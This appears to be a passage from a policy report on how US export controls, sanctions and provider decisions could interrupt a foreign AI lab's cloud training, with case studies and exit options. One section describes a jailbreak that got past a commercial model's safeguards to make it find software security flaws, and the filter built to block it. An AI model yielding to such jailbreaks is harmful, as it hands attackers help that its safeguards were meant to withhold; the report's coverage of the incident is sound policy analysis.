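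Garekar describes the result in Singapore as a two-tier system, with strict licensing for local operators and an exemption for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Malaysian group YTL, for instance, develops a language model called ILMU and runs its own Nvidia data centre in Johor. It now needs American permission for its next delivery of chips, while Microsoft does not need it for a data centre in the same state. If YTL's application took six months, a Malaysian lab that needed chips sooner would have good reason to rent from Microsoft.

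In the first week, Nvidia told manufacturers including Dell and Supermicro to stop sending servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report. Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries* (2026) both summarise the report. Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Neither article says whether American hyperscalers' orders were still being shipped. If they were, the advantage for American clouds has already taken effect, but if the halt covered everyone, it was mostly caution by Nvidia.

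The requirement's effect may be limited. It applies to new shipments, so a lab can keep renting chips that a local company has already installed. AI Singapore, which needed only 32 chips to adapt its larger model, can probably find that many without a new import. South Korea, Japan and India are not among the five countries, so Upstage and its Korean competitors can keep buying through Korean operators. A lab with no American cloud nearby may turn to a Chinese one, although Chinese companies need a licence for American chips wherever they operate.

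The rule probably steers labs in the five countries towards American clouds when they need large amounts of new computing. Its stated aim was to stop diversion to China, and exempting American parent companies fits that aim, since the US government can punish them more easily than a company in Johor. Whatever the motive, each lab that moves to an American operator becomes one more customer the US government could reach through sanctions.

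This reverses part of the Diffusion Rule, which would have limited American operators too. Under the old quotas, a hyperscaler could have put no more than 7% of its AI computing in Malaysia. The new rule lets it put any amount there if the shipments are reported, while its local competitors wait for licences. The effect will depend mostly on how long they wait. If BIS approves ordinary applications within a few weeks, few labs will switch providers because of the delay.

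Singapore's government responded cautiously, with two ministries announcing that they were studying the measure and exploring "trusted access for Singapore companies" with American officials. It has some reason for caution, because BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, links the rule's timing to pressure on the Commerce Department over smuggling and to President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping that week. A rule with such political origins may change quickly, and BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027.

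### What the rule means for a European lab

The remote-access control does not target European labs. France, Germany and Sweden are not in Group D:5, so Mistral can rent as many American-operated chips as before, in Sweden or anywhere else. These countries are also not among the five with a new licence requirement. The remote-access control would apply to a European lab as a customer only if the lab's ultimate parent were headquartered in an embargoed country.

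However, Mistral also rents out American-designed chips at its own French sites. It would need a licence from the US government to rent more than about 300 GB300s to a Chinese company, even though Mistral and its sites are French. The United States claims this authority under the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to chips made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster points out that the November rule keeps this provision's worldwide scope for advanced chips. A French operator can therefore fall outside the sanctions law that binds American providers and still be subject to American export conditions on its chips.

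Washington could extend the chip controls to Europe without a new act of Congress. Under the November rule, the Commerce Secretary can add a country to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS can also tell a company by letter that certain shipments now need a licence, as it did with Nvidia's sales to China in 2022. Either method could deny a French lab its next chips, but to make CoreWeave end an existing rental, the government would need sanctions, a new regulation or a new statute.

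Sanctions are a much more serious political step than a licence requirement. The US government can cite smuggling to justify a licence requirement, and BIS can relax it company by company. To sanction a leading French lab, the president would have to declare that it belonged to a foreign threat to the United States, and France would treat that as a hostile act.

### Laws and promises on the other side

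European law protects data better than it protects a service. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where this would conflict with European or national law. That could include a lab's weights, which data protection law mostly does not cover. France's 1968 blocking statute forbids handing sensitive business and technical documents to foreign authorities except through treaty channels. American judges, who weigh the statute as one consideration, have often ordered disclosure despite it, and the penalties for breaking it are small.

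The EU also has a 1996 blocking statute that forbids European companies, including European subsidiaries of American ones, from complying with the US sanctions laws listed in its annex. Those laws mainly concern Cuba and Iran. If the United States sanctioned a French lab, the European Commission could try to add the measure to the annex.

A case about telephone lines suggests how much a blocking statute would help. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended its contracts with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli Iran, which the United States had just put back under sanctions. The bank sued. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2021 that the EU's blocking statute applied even though no American authority had given the company a specific order, and that a court could annul the termination. But it told the German courts to consider whether keeping the customer would cause the company disproportionate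 economic loss. Telekom Deutschland's parent, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half of its revenue in the United States. An American cloud company's subsidiary would have an even stronger argument that it faced such a loss, and more reason to prefer a European fine to an American prosecution.

Sweden could in theory order an operator to keep the machines in its territory running, but it could not easily restore a closed account unless somebody in Sweden held the passwords and knew how to run the cloud software.

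To reassure European customers, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised in April 2025 that the company would "promptly and vigorously" contest any government order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary. He said Microsoft would write this promise into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It would also keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland so that European partners could take over if its legal challenge failed.

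Microsoft's promise gives some protection to a government, which could sue over a broken contract, but less to a lab. Microsoft made the promise binding only for public authorities, and Smith described a general suspension in Europe, whereas sanctions would more likely name one customer. The promise also doesn't bind CoreWeave. Even a provider that challenges an order in court must usually obey it in the meantime, unless a judge suspends it. If the judge took three weeks to do so, a lab in the middle of a 96-day run would lose at least three weeks. Some providers offer sovereign clouds as a further protection, but a lab would still have to be able to move its training there.

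### What China can require of its providers

China has broader legal powers over its cloud companies than the United States has over its own, and Chinese companies have fewer ways to resist. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical assistance to the police and security services. Like the CLOUD Act, these laws mainly concern access to information, but they don't require a warrant from an independent court.

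Beijing could use the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 to cut off a foreign lab. The law lets the government put foreign organisations on a list and forbid or restrict Chinese companies' dealings with them. It was written for retaliation against foreign sanctions, but its terms are vague enough to cover much else. Officials might not need a formal order, because Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent depend on the state's goodwill for licences and contracts. A public promise to fight the government in court, like the one Microsoft made, would hardly be credible from any of them.

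Fewer foreign labs are exposed to these powers. In the Oxford count, Chinese companies operated at least 17 cloud regions with AI chips outside China. None of the labs traced so far trained its main models there. A lab in Jakarta or São Paulo that moved to Alibaba's cloud to avoid American licensing would not be affected by an order to an American operator, but Beijing could order Alibaba to close the lab's account.

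## What happened when access was cut

The laws on sanctions and export controls matter to a lab only if governments use them and companies obey. Four recent cases show how American technology companies behave when a government or their own policy gives them reason to cut off a customer. None of the customers was training a model at the time.

| Who lost access | Who decided, and on what basis | How fast | What they lost | How it ended |
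|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users of two Anthropic models, June 2026 | US Commerce Department, export control law | Within hours | Two new models, but not the older ones | The department withdrew the order after 18 days |
| Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, 2025 | US president, sanctions law; accounts differ on who closed the account | Within about three months | His work email | He moved to a Swiss provider |
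| Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner, July 2025 | Microsoft, in response to EU sanctions | Four days | Email and internal messaging | Microsoft restored the service about eight days later, during a lawsuit |
| An Israeli military unit, September 2025 | Microsoft, under its terms of service | Seven weeks after the first press report | Some storage and AI services | The unit had reportedly moved its data out by then |

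### The order to Anthropic

The American lab Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable has strong safeguards and was meant for the general public. Mythos has fewer, and only a small number of vetted organisations could use it, to defend software against attack. On 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

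Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and had used it to make Fable find security flaws in software. Amazon's chief executive discussed the matter with US officials on the day of the order. Anthropic is an American company, so the government could address the order to it directly and didn't need Amazon's control over the machines.

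The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic considered the flaws minor. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reports that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one attack Amazon's researchers had demonstrated. If so, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese lab.

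Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening, even though its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a probable misunderstanding. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk, so it was willing to sue the government, but it complied first and negotiated afterwards. There is little reason to expect CoreWeave to resist longer if an order named Mistral.

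The order cut a lab in Paris off from two American models. Its rented chips kept running, and so did any training on them. Engineers who wrote their code with Fable had to switch to an older model or a competitor's, which may have slowed them a little.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The letter cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. It lets the department immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter. According to Just Security, an American law and policy journal, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly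 to companies exporting chips and chip-making equipment to China.

The law firm Mayer Brown considers the June letter new in two ways. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, since even the Diffusion Rule covered only the weights. It had also never treated using a model over the internet as an export, and its website still carried advisory opinions on cloud computing in which it took the opposite view. The House voted for the Remote Access Security Act in January, which suggests that most members thought the department didn't yet have power over remote access.

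*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, examines the weakest step in the argument. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The rules require a "release" of technology or source code, and the department said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code.

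The government could reply that a model's answers can reveal the technology behind it. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. This is a real problem for American labs, but as the Harvard essay points out, the deemed-export rule expressly exempts finished programs, which carry a similar risk because programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from them.

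Rozenshtein suggested a theory that avoids the question of release: a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a cyber weapon, and the user certainly receives the answer. This theory is hard to apply to the letter, which restricted the whole model and so covered a Canadian lawyer's contract summaries as well as an attacker's code. Rozenshtein still thought the order had a plausible legal basis, but he was writing a day before Bloomberg published the letter. Now that the text is known, the military-intelligence ground looks especially weak, because it concerns a few named countries and the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

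The same dispute affects rented computing. If the June reasoning is sound, the department could send CoreWeave a letter requiring a licence to serve Mistral, and the training would stop that evening without sanctions or a new regulation. Mayer Brown warns that the reasoning could extend to a wide range of cloud services. But it would be harder to defend for a rented cluster, because a lab that rents chips mostly gets back the results of its own code, whereas a model's answers contain information from an American product. The November rule on remote access attaches its conditions to the chips, so it didn't rely on the June reasoning.

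### The lawsuit and the return of access

No court has decided whether the letter was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the model "integral" to its platform. Legion asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's powers and that Fable and its answers fell under the exemption for informational materials, which had helped TikTok in 2020. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the department can try the same reasoning again.

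The government had begun to relax the order on 26 June, when a second letter let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. The letter also gave access to foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable stayed off, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, probably because the government knew exactly who would be using it.

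OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the same time without any export order. It released the model only to a small group of partners at first, because the government had asked it to, and it told the government who they were. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) mentions the request alongside the Anthropic case. An American cloud company might comply with a similar request, and a foreign lab waiting for chips might never learn why they were late.

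On 30 June a third letter withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day, and access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds soon followed. The passage of the letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) sets no conditions, but Anthropic had made concessions by then. It had trained a new filter that blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to powerful new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and a "significant" amount of computing for testing and research.

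Not all foreign organisations regained access. In its 30 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its international partners. The law no longer required a licence by then, so these partners were waiting for informal approval.

A foreign lab's cutoff could last longer than the June one, which ended in less than three weeks. The June order took a popular product away from Americans and disrupted a leading American company that was preparing to go public. Rozenshtein adds that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. An order against Mistral would put much less pressure on Washington, because CoreWeave knows which account is Mistral's and could close it without affecting anyone else.

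A 19-day cut, as long as Fable was off, would do limited damage to a training run. If the lab had a recent checkpoint and got the same chips back, a 96-day run would take about a fifth longer. If its rivals were doubling their computing every year, the lab's computing would fall by about 3.5% relative to theirs. The greater harm might come afterwards, when lenders and customers asked whether access could be cut again.

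### The prosecutor's email

On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order allowing sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first official listed. American companies could no longer provide services to him. In May the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

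Many Europeans concluded that Microsoft had cut off the court on Washington's orders, which Microsoft disputes. In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft (2025) said it had been in contact with the court since February, during the process in which the "sanctioned official" was disconnected, and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to journalists in June, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

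These statements are consistent with Microsoft having closed one person's account. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the New York Times that the company did this in consultation with the court. A Microsoft representative later told British MPs that the court had turned off the service, "not Microsoft". The company then apologised for an "inaccuracy" and asked Parliament to correct the evidence, according to a summary of The Register's report in Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. Most likely, then, Microsoft took part in disconnecting Khan while the rest of the court kept its service.

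Microsoft also seems to have had some discretion. The US government sanctioned four of the court's judges in June 2025, and Microsoft, which had changed its policy in the meantime, said it had not suspended their accounts. Sanctions law was the same for the judges as for Khan, so the law alone isn't enough to predict how a provider will treat a sanctioned customer. But providers may not have the same discretion over a large training cluster, because it is far more valuable than an email account and much harder to portray as incidental to serving an unsanctioned organisation.

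The case suggests that Washington could put narrower pressure on a lab by sanctioning a chief scientist or a major owner instead of the company. If the cloud company followed the Khan precedent, it would close that person's account and keep serving the lab. Sanctions on a majority owner would be worse for the lab, because US sanctions automatically extend to companies at least half owned by sanctioned parties.

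The court decided to replace Microsoft's software, but it may still depend partly on the company. An expert quoted in the University of Reading's *ICC stops use of Microsoft expert comment* points out that the court's platform for managing evidence was also built in partnership with Microsoft.

### An Indian refinery and European sanctions

Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest refineries, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of it. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025 as part of its response to the war in Ukraine. Four days later Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, and staff lost access to Outlook email and to Teams, Microsoft's messaging program.

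Neither India nor the United States had ordered Microsoft to suspend Nayara's services. Nayara complained that neither country's law required the suspension, and that Microsoft had given no notice and was blocking its access to data and software it had paid for. Microsoft probably acted because EU sanctions bind its European subsidiaries and its business in Europe. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, before any judgment. The EU sanctions were still in force, and Microsoft said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU.

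The Nayara case adds to the list of governments that could interrupt a lab's training. Microsoft has too much business in Europe to ignore EU rules, even though neither it nor Nayara is based there. An Indian lab that rents from an American cloud company could therefore be vulnerable to EU decisions as well as American ones. France and its EU partners have some of the same leverage over American operators.

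The quick restoration also shows that the customer's home state can put pressure on the provider. Microsoft has offices, staff and many customers in India, so a Delhi court had ways to enforce a judgment against it. A French court would have similar powers over Microsoft in a dispute about Mistral. Such powers would be less effective if Microsoft were obeying US sanctions.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

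On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit such use. On 25 September the company's president wrote to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that Microsoft had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He mentioned no government order and presented the move as the company's own decision.

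Microsoft had examined its own accounts, internal documents and emails, but not the unit's files. Its records included evidence of how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft couldn't obtain because of its privacy commitments to customers. A provider can thus see how much a customer uses without seeing what for. A rule against training a certain kind of model might be just as hard to enforce until someone outside the company reported a violation.

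The unit had seven weeks' warning between the first article and Smith's message. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of that article. A lab's weights and checkpoints are thousands of times smaller, so a lab with the same warning would have plenty of time to copy them.

Smith also stressed that Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. The company could withdraw particular services from one unit and leave the rest of a friendly government's contracts in place. A lab may therefore lose access to its training machines because of a provider's own policy, even when the provider's government has no dispute with the lab.

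### No known case of a lab being stopped

No government is publicly known to have made a cloud company stop a friendly state's lab from training a model. The nearest example is perhaps G42, an Emirati AI company. In 2023 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips going to parts of the Middle East, and American officials pressed G42 to give up its Chinese suppliers, above all Huawei. G42 agreed, and its research continued. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company under an agreement that gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments.

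The risk of a forced shutdown may be close to zero, but the lack of a case is not enough evidence to establish that. Suppose ten labs in friendly states have each rented training clusters from American companies for three years, giving 30 lab-years without a forced shutdown. If the yearly risk for each lab were constant and independent of the others, this record would be compatible with a risk of up to about 10%, at the 95% confidence level. With only five such labs, the limit would be nearly 20%.

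Some interventions would also stay hidden. Is-informed letters are normally confidential, and the public learned of the June order mainly because Anthropic announced it. A delayed renewal or a smaller allocation of chips would be even harder to trace to a government.

American companies have a reason to resist such requests. Microsoft's Hugh Milward told British MPs at a parliamentary hearing that the American government has an interest in continuing to export its technology services, and that "the infrastructure we build in the UK is not on wheels" (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The argument about exports has some force, and similar concerns about the AI industry gave Washington a reason to settle with Anthropic. The location of the servers is less reassuring, because an operator can close an account without moving them.

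Washington may also have held back because it had little to gain by stopping foreign labs. Labs in France, South Korea and the Emirates have mostly trained models less capable than the best American ones. Washington would have more reason to act if a lab trained above an agreed limit or came close to overtaking the American leaders, but no lab on record so far has done either.

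## Whether a lab can leave its provider

Losing a provider is an inconvenience if the lab can resume training elsewhere within two weeks. But if the lab needs two years to find other machines, the provider's refusal amounts to a veto, and the government that can order the refusal has a large say in what the lab develops. If the lab's rivals double their computing every year, a two-week delay reduces its computing relative to theirs by less than 3%, and a two-year delay reduces it by 75%.

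### How long a move takes

To estimate how long a lab would need to change providers, an analyst needs to know how much computing capacity the lab must replace, which suppliers have that much available, how long it takes to arrange contracts and obtain power and chips, and how much software the lab must rewrite. The analyst must also check whether the new supplier is subject to the same government as the old one.

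A lab that loses its provider can often replace the lost chips with fewer new ones, because newer chips are faster. About 1,200 GB300s have the same peak rate as 3,000 H200s, and about 500 could replace the 4,096 A100s that trained Falcon. Many firms could supply a few hundred chips, so an American refusal would hardly delay a run at the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP. But very few operators outside the United States and China have the 10,000 or more linked chips that a frontier run may need.

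Free capacity is hard to measure from outside. Mistral AI (2026) calls European computing capacity "scarce, fragmented, and difficult to secure", but it also sells such capacity. The explanatory text of the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) also suggests that capacity is scarce. It reports that EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three foreign hyperscalers hold over 70%. These figures cover the whole cloud market, so they are weak evidence of how many AI chips are idle.

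In Europe, the contract is rarely the slowest part of leaving a cloud provider. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has let customers leave most cloud services with at most two months' notice, and the old provider normally has to help them move within another 30 days. From January 2027, providers may no longer charge for the move, but they may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, which could be heavy for a lab that has reserved thousands of chips for years. The right to leave at short notice doesn't help a lab whose provider has cut it off, and that lab would still have to find another cluster itself.

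Getting power to a data centre usually takes longer than getting chips. Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia's predesigned "AI factories", complete computing systems for a data centre, can be ready in as little as 90 days. But *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* says that grid connections, substations, cooling and permits take much longer than installing computers. It also rates training as less portable than serving models or ordinary data analysis, because a training cluster needs so much power, cooling and network capacity in one place.

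Software is a minor obstacle to leaving if the lab moves from one Nvidia cluster to another. Its engineers have to adapt the code to different storage and networks, which might take days or weeks. Moving to chips from AMD or Intel would require extensive rewriting, according to Stanford HAI. A lab that has written its code for chips designed by its cloud provider, such as Amazon's Trainium, would face similar rewriting if it left, because few of those chips are available elsewhere.

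Most of these steps can run in parallel, so the slowest one largely determines the delay. Suppose a lab loses its 3,000 H200s on day 48 of a 96-day run and has a recent checkpoint. If another operator has the chips free, and it takes three weeks to sign the contract and two to adapt the code, the run finishes about three weeks late. If the lab has to fit out an existing hall, it may lose a year. A new building with a new grid connection could take two or three years.

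### Where the lab could go

Providers don't publish how many chips they have free, so the waiting times for rented chips in this table are rough guesses.

| Way out | Size | Wait | Who could then stop a run at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another American cloud | Up to frontier size | Weeks, if chips are free | The US government, as before |
| A European or Asian operator | Mostly hundreds or thousands of chips | Weeks to months | The operator's home state and the host state |
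| A public supercomputer | A share of up to 24,000 chips | Probably months | The host state and the machine's public owners |
| An EU AI gigafactory | About 100,000 chips each, as planned | Probably until 2028 or later | The host state |
| The lab's own data centre | Whatever it can finance | One to three years | The host state |

The lab's home state could also order its directors to stop in every one of these cases.

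Switching to another American cloud helps a lab if its provider turned it away for the provider's own reasons, such as a chip shortage or a dispute over the terms of service. Switching might also help briefly if the US government had sent an order to only one company, until officials sent the same order to the new provider. It would not help against sanctions, which bind every American company at once.

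Europe has some cloud operators large enough to be useful. Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia launched an industrial AI cloud in Germany in late 2025, planned for up to 10,000 chips. Nscale, a British company, rents out chips in data centres that it owns and runs, mostly in Europe, and provides tools for training models. But a European operator might still give in to pressure from the American government. Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary dropped Bank Melli Iran as a customer without an order from any American authority, and it might treat a sanctioned lab the same way. Nscale has a presence in the United States too. An operator without American customers, lenders or subsidiaries would be safer, but would probably still want to buy more Nvidia chips.

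Of the advanced chips that the OECD counted at three South Korean cloud companies, government projects leave fewer than 2,700 for everyone else.

Public supercomputers are larger than most European commercial clusters. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each with roughly the same peak speed as an H100, so an eighth of the machine could replace the 3,000 H200s. The lab would have to apply for time and compete with climate scientists and physicists. A 96-day run on 3,000 chips takes 6.9 million chip-hours, which is a large request for a shared machine. A company that trains large models all year round would struggle to rely on such grants of computing time.

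The EU's planned AI gigafactories would be big enough for a frontier training run. The Commission's 2025 plan is for up to five, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. But no gigafactory is finished, so a lab that loses its cluster this winter can't train in one. Even after one is finished, the lab would have to share it with many other users.

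A lab with its own data centre doesn't depend on a cloud operator, but it has to start building long before it needs the machines. Mistral has done this, and its chips near Paris give it an alternative to cloud providers that it lacked in 2023. It could move a run that needs 3,000 H200s onto about 9% of the 13,800 GB300s it financed there, if it were willing to take them away from other work. An American cloud company probably can no longer block a Mistral run of that size, but a run needing 100,000 chips would be too large for that site.

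### Public help in Europe and India

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would make it easier to build data centres in Europe, with the aim of tripling the EU's capacity within five to seven years. In designated "acceleration zones", authorities would have to decide on permits within 12 months of a complete application. That would remove one cause of delay, though a permitted data centre would still need a grid connection and chips.

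The Act is not yet law. The Commission proposed it on 3 June 2026, and MEPs presented a report on it on 11 November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still classed it as legislation in progress. According to the briefing, several European groups support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on a text. Most of the rules would apply only a year after the Act enters into force, so if the two sides agree in 2027, those rules would apply in 2028 at the earliest.

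The best-known part of the proposal sets four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy. A private lab could still rent from any provider. It might benefit indirectly if public contracts gave European operators the income to buy more chips. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion and Warso (2026) doubt that the Act would move much public spending and expect it to preserve the status quo.

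The proposal treats the power to interrupt a service separately from the power to read data, a distinction missing from much of the European debate. Under Article 18, a provider controlled from outside the EU could qualify for level 3 only if its home country met several conditions. One is that the country has no measures to compel the provider to disrupt its service or apply sanctions, unless European law accepts those measures. Another is that it has no measures to impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. On a plain reading, the United States would fail the first condition because of its sanctions law and the second because of its export controls. But the Commission would decide, and the US government would surely lobby against a refusal.

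India's government has taken a quicker route by subsidising chips that private companies have already installed. Under its IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024, it had signed up more than 38,000 GPUs by late 2025, which researchers and start-ups could rent for an average of about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. In February 2026 it announced another 20,000. The government also chose a start-up, Sarvam AI, to develop what Stanford HAI describes as the country's first indigenous foundation model, and allotted the company 4,096 H100 GPUs for six months.

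Sarvam's 4,096 H100s alone could replace the cluster in the example above, since at 40% utilisation they would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 71 days. The operators in the scheme are mostly Indian, so the US government has no American cloud company to instruct. An Indian lab that lost its American provider could apply for a domestic cluster of useful size, if the Indian government considered its work important enough. The scheme's 38,000 chips couldn't host a single frontier training run, because they are of several types and belong to many companies. The scheme also gives the Indian government leverage over the labs, because it can decline to renew their allocations.

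### Sovereign clouds

Hyperscalers offer a compromise, a "sovereign" cloud that uses their technology but limits foreign access to it or control over it. The scope of those limits varies. In a joint statement with its German counterpart, the BSI, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI (2025) listed confidentiality, availability and control of the infrastructure among the risks of relying on foreign technology. Confidentiality concerns who can read a lab's data, while availability and control bear on whether someone can stop its training run.

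Stanford HAI's brief of July 2026 divides these products into three tiers. In the first, the hyperscaler owns and runs the cloud and adds technical controls. In the second, a local partner runs a cloud built on the hyperscaler's technology. In the third, the cloud is disconnected from the hyperscaler's network and sometimes from the internet. Stanford HAI discusses Amazon's European cloud alongside the second tier, but Amazon owns that cloud, so it has its own row here.

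| Kind of cloud | Example | Could a US order expose stored data? | Could it stop a run at once? | Could it hinder later runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run by the hyperscaler, with added controls | Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | Only in encrypted form, if the customer keeps the keys | Yes | Yes |
| Owned by the hyperscaler, run separately in the EU | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Possibly, through the parent company | Probably, if the subsidiary complies | Yes |
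| Run by a local partner | S3NS, Bleu | Not easily | Not directly | Yes, by stopping updates and support |
| Disconnected | Google Distributed Cloud, in its disconnected form | Not remotely | Not remotely | Yes, by stopping updates and new equipment |

Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud lets customers keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems and withdraw access at any time. This protects stored files well, but not a training run, because Microsoft still operates the machines and can shut down a job even if it can't read the contents. Microsoft and Amazon promise to fight suspension orders in court, and Stanford HAI takes these promises as an admission that American jurisdiction still applies.

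The French company S3NS, majority-owned by the defence and technology group Thales, uses Google's cloud technology. The telecoms company Orange and the IT firm Capgemini founded Bleu, also a French company, to run Microsoft's. Both have sought SecNumCloud, ANSSI's demanding security qualification, which includes tests of immunity to foreign law. Stanford HAI describes them as still pursuing it, whereas Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* implies that ANSSI has already granted it.

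The staff of S3NS, a French company, control access to its cloud, so an American order to Google would not by itself close a lab's account there. But the order could stop Google from supplying software updates and technical help. A training run with 50 days left could probably finish on the software already installed. Over a year or two, unrepaired faults and security holes would make the cloud harder to use. S3NS might also drop a sanctioned lab to protect Thales's business in the United States, or to keep Google's help for its other customers. Hogan Lovells reports that ANSSI has acknowledged the limits of qualifying companies that depend on American technology.

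Amazon's arrangement gives less legal protection. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud is physically and logically separate from Amazon's other systems, and staff who live in the EU run it. But Amazon owns it entirely, through German subsidiaries. The US government could order the parent company to cut off a customer, and the parent could pressure the subsidiaries' managers or replace them. The separation might gain the lab some time, and perhaps a hearing in a German court, but the lab would be unwise to plan a 96-day run around it.

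An American company could not remotely switch off a fully disconnected cloud, because it would have no link to it. Stanford HAI finds that governments use such clouds mostly for defence, national security and critical infrastructure, and it raises doubts about how disconnected some of them are. A lab would also need one with thousands of linked chips, and at that size it would be close to running its own data centre with someone else's software.

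In April 2026 the BSI published criteria for cloud autonomy that offer a useful test for all of these products. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Criteria enabling Cloud Computing Autonomy (C3A)* describes them as non-binding. One criterion requires that the service keep running, with no loss of availability or security, when it is disconnected from the non-European operator, and that the provider have a documented procedure for this. A lab could ask a provider to demonstrate the procedure during a training run.

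heise's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign* quotes a BSI official, Caspers, on offerings such as Amazon's: "you won't be able to operate such offerings completely decoupled for years to come". The wording is ambiguous. If he meant that nobody can yet run them disconnected, they are no use as an exit. If he meant that they can't stay disconnected for years on end, a lab could still finish a run of three months.

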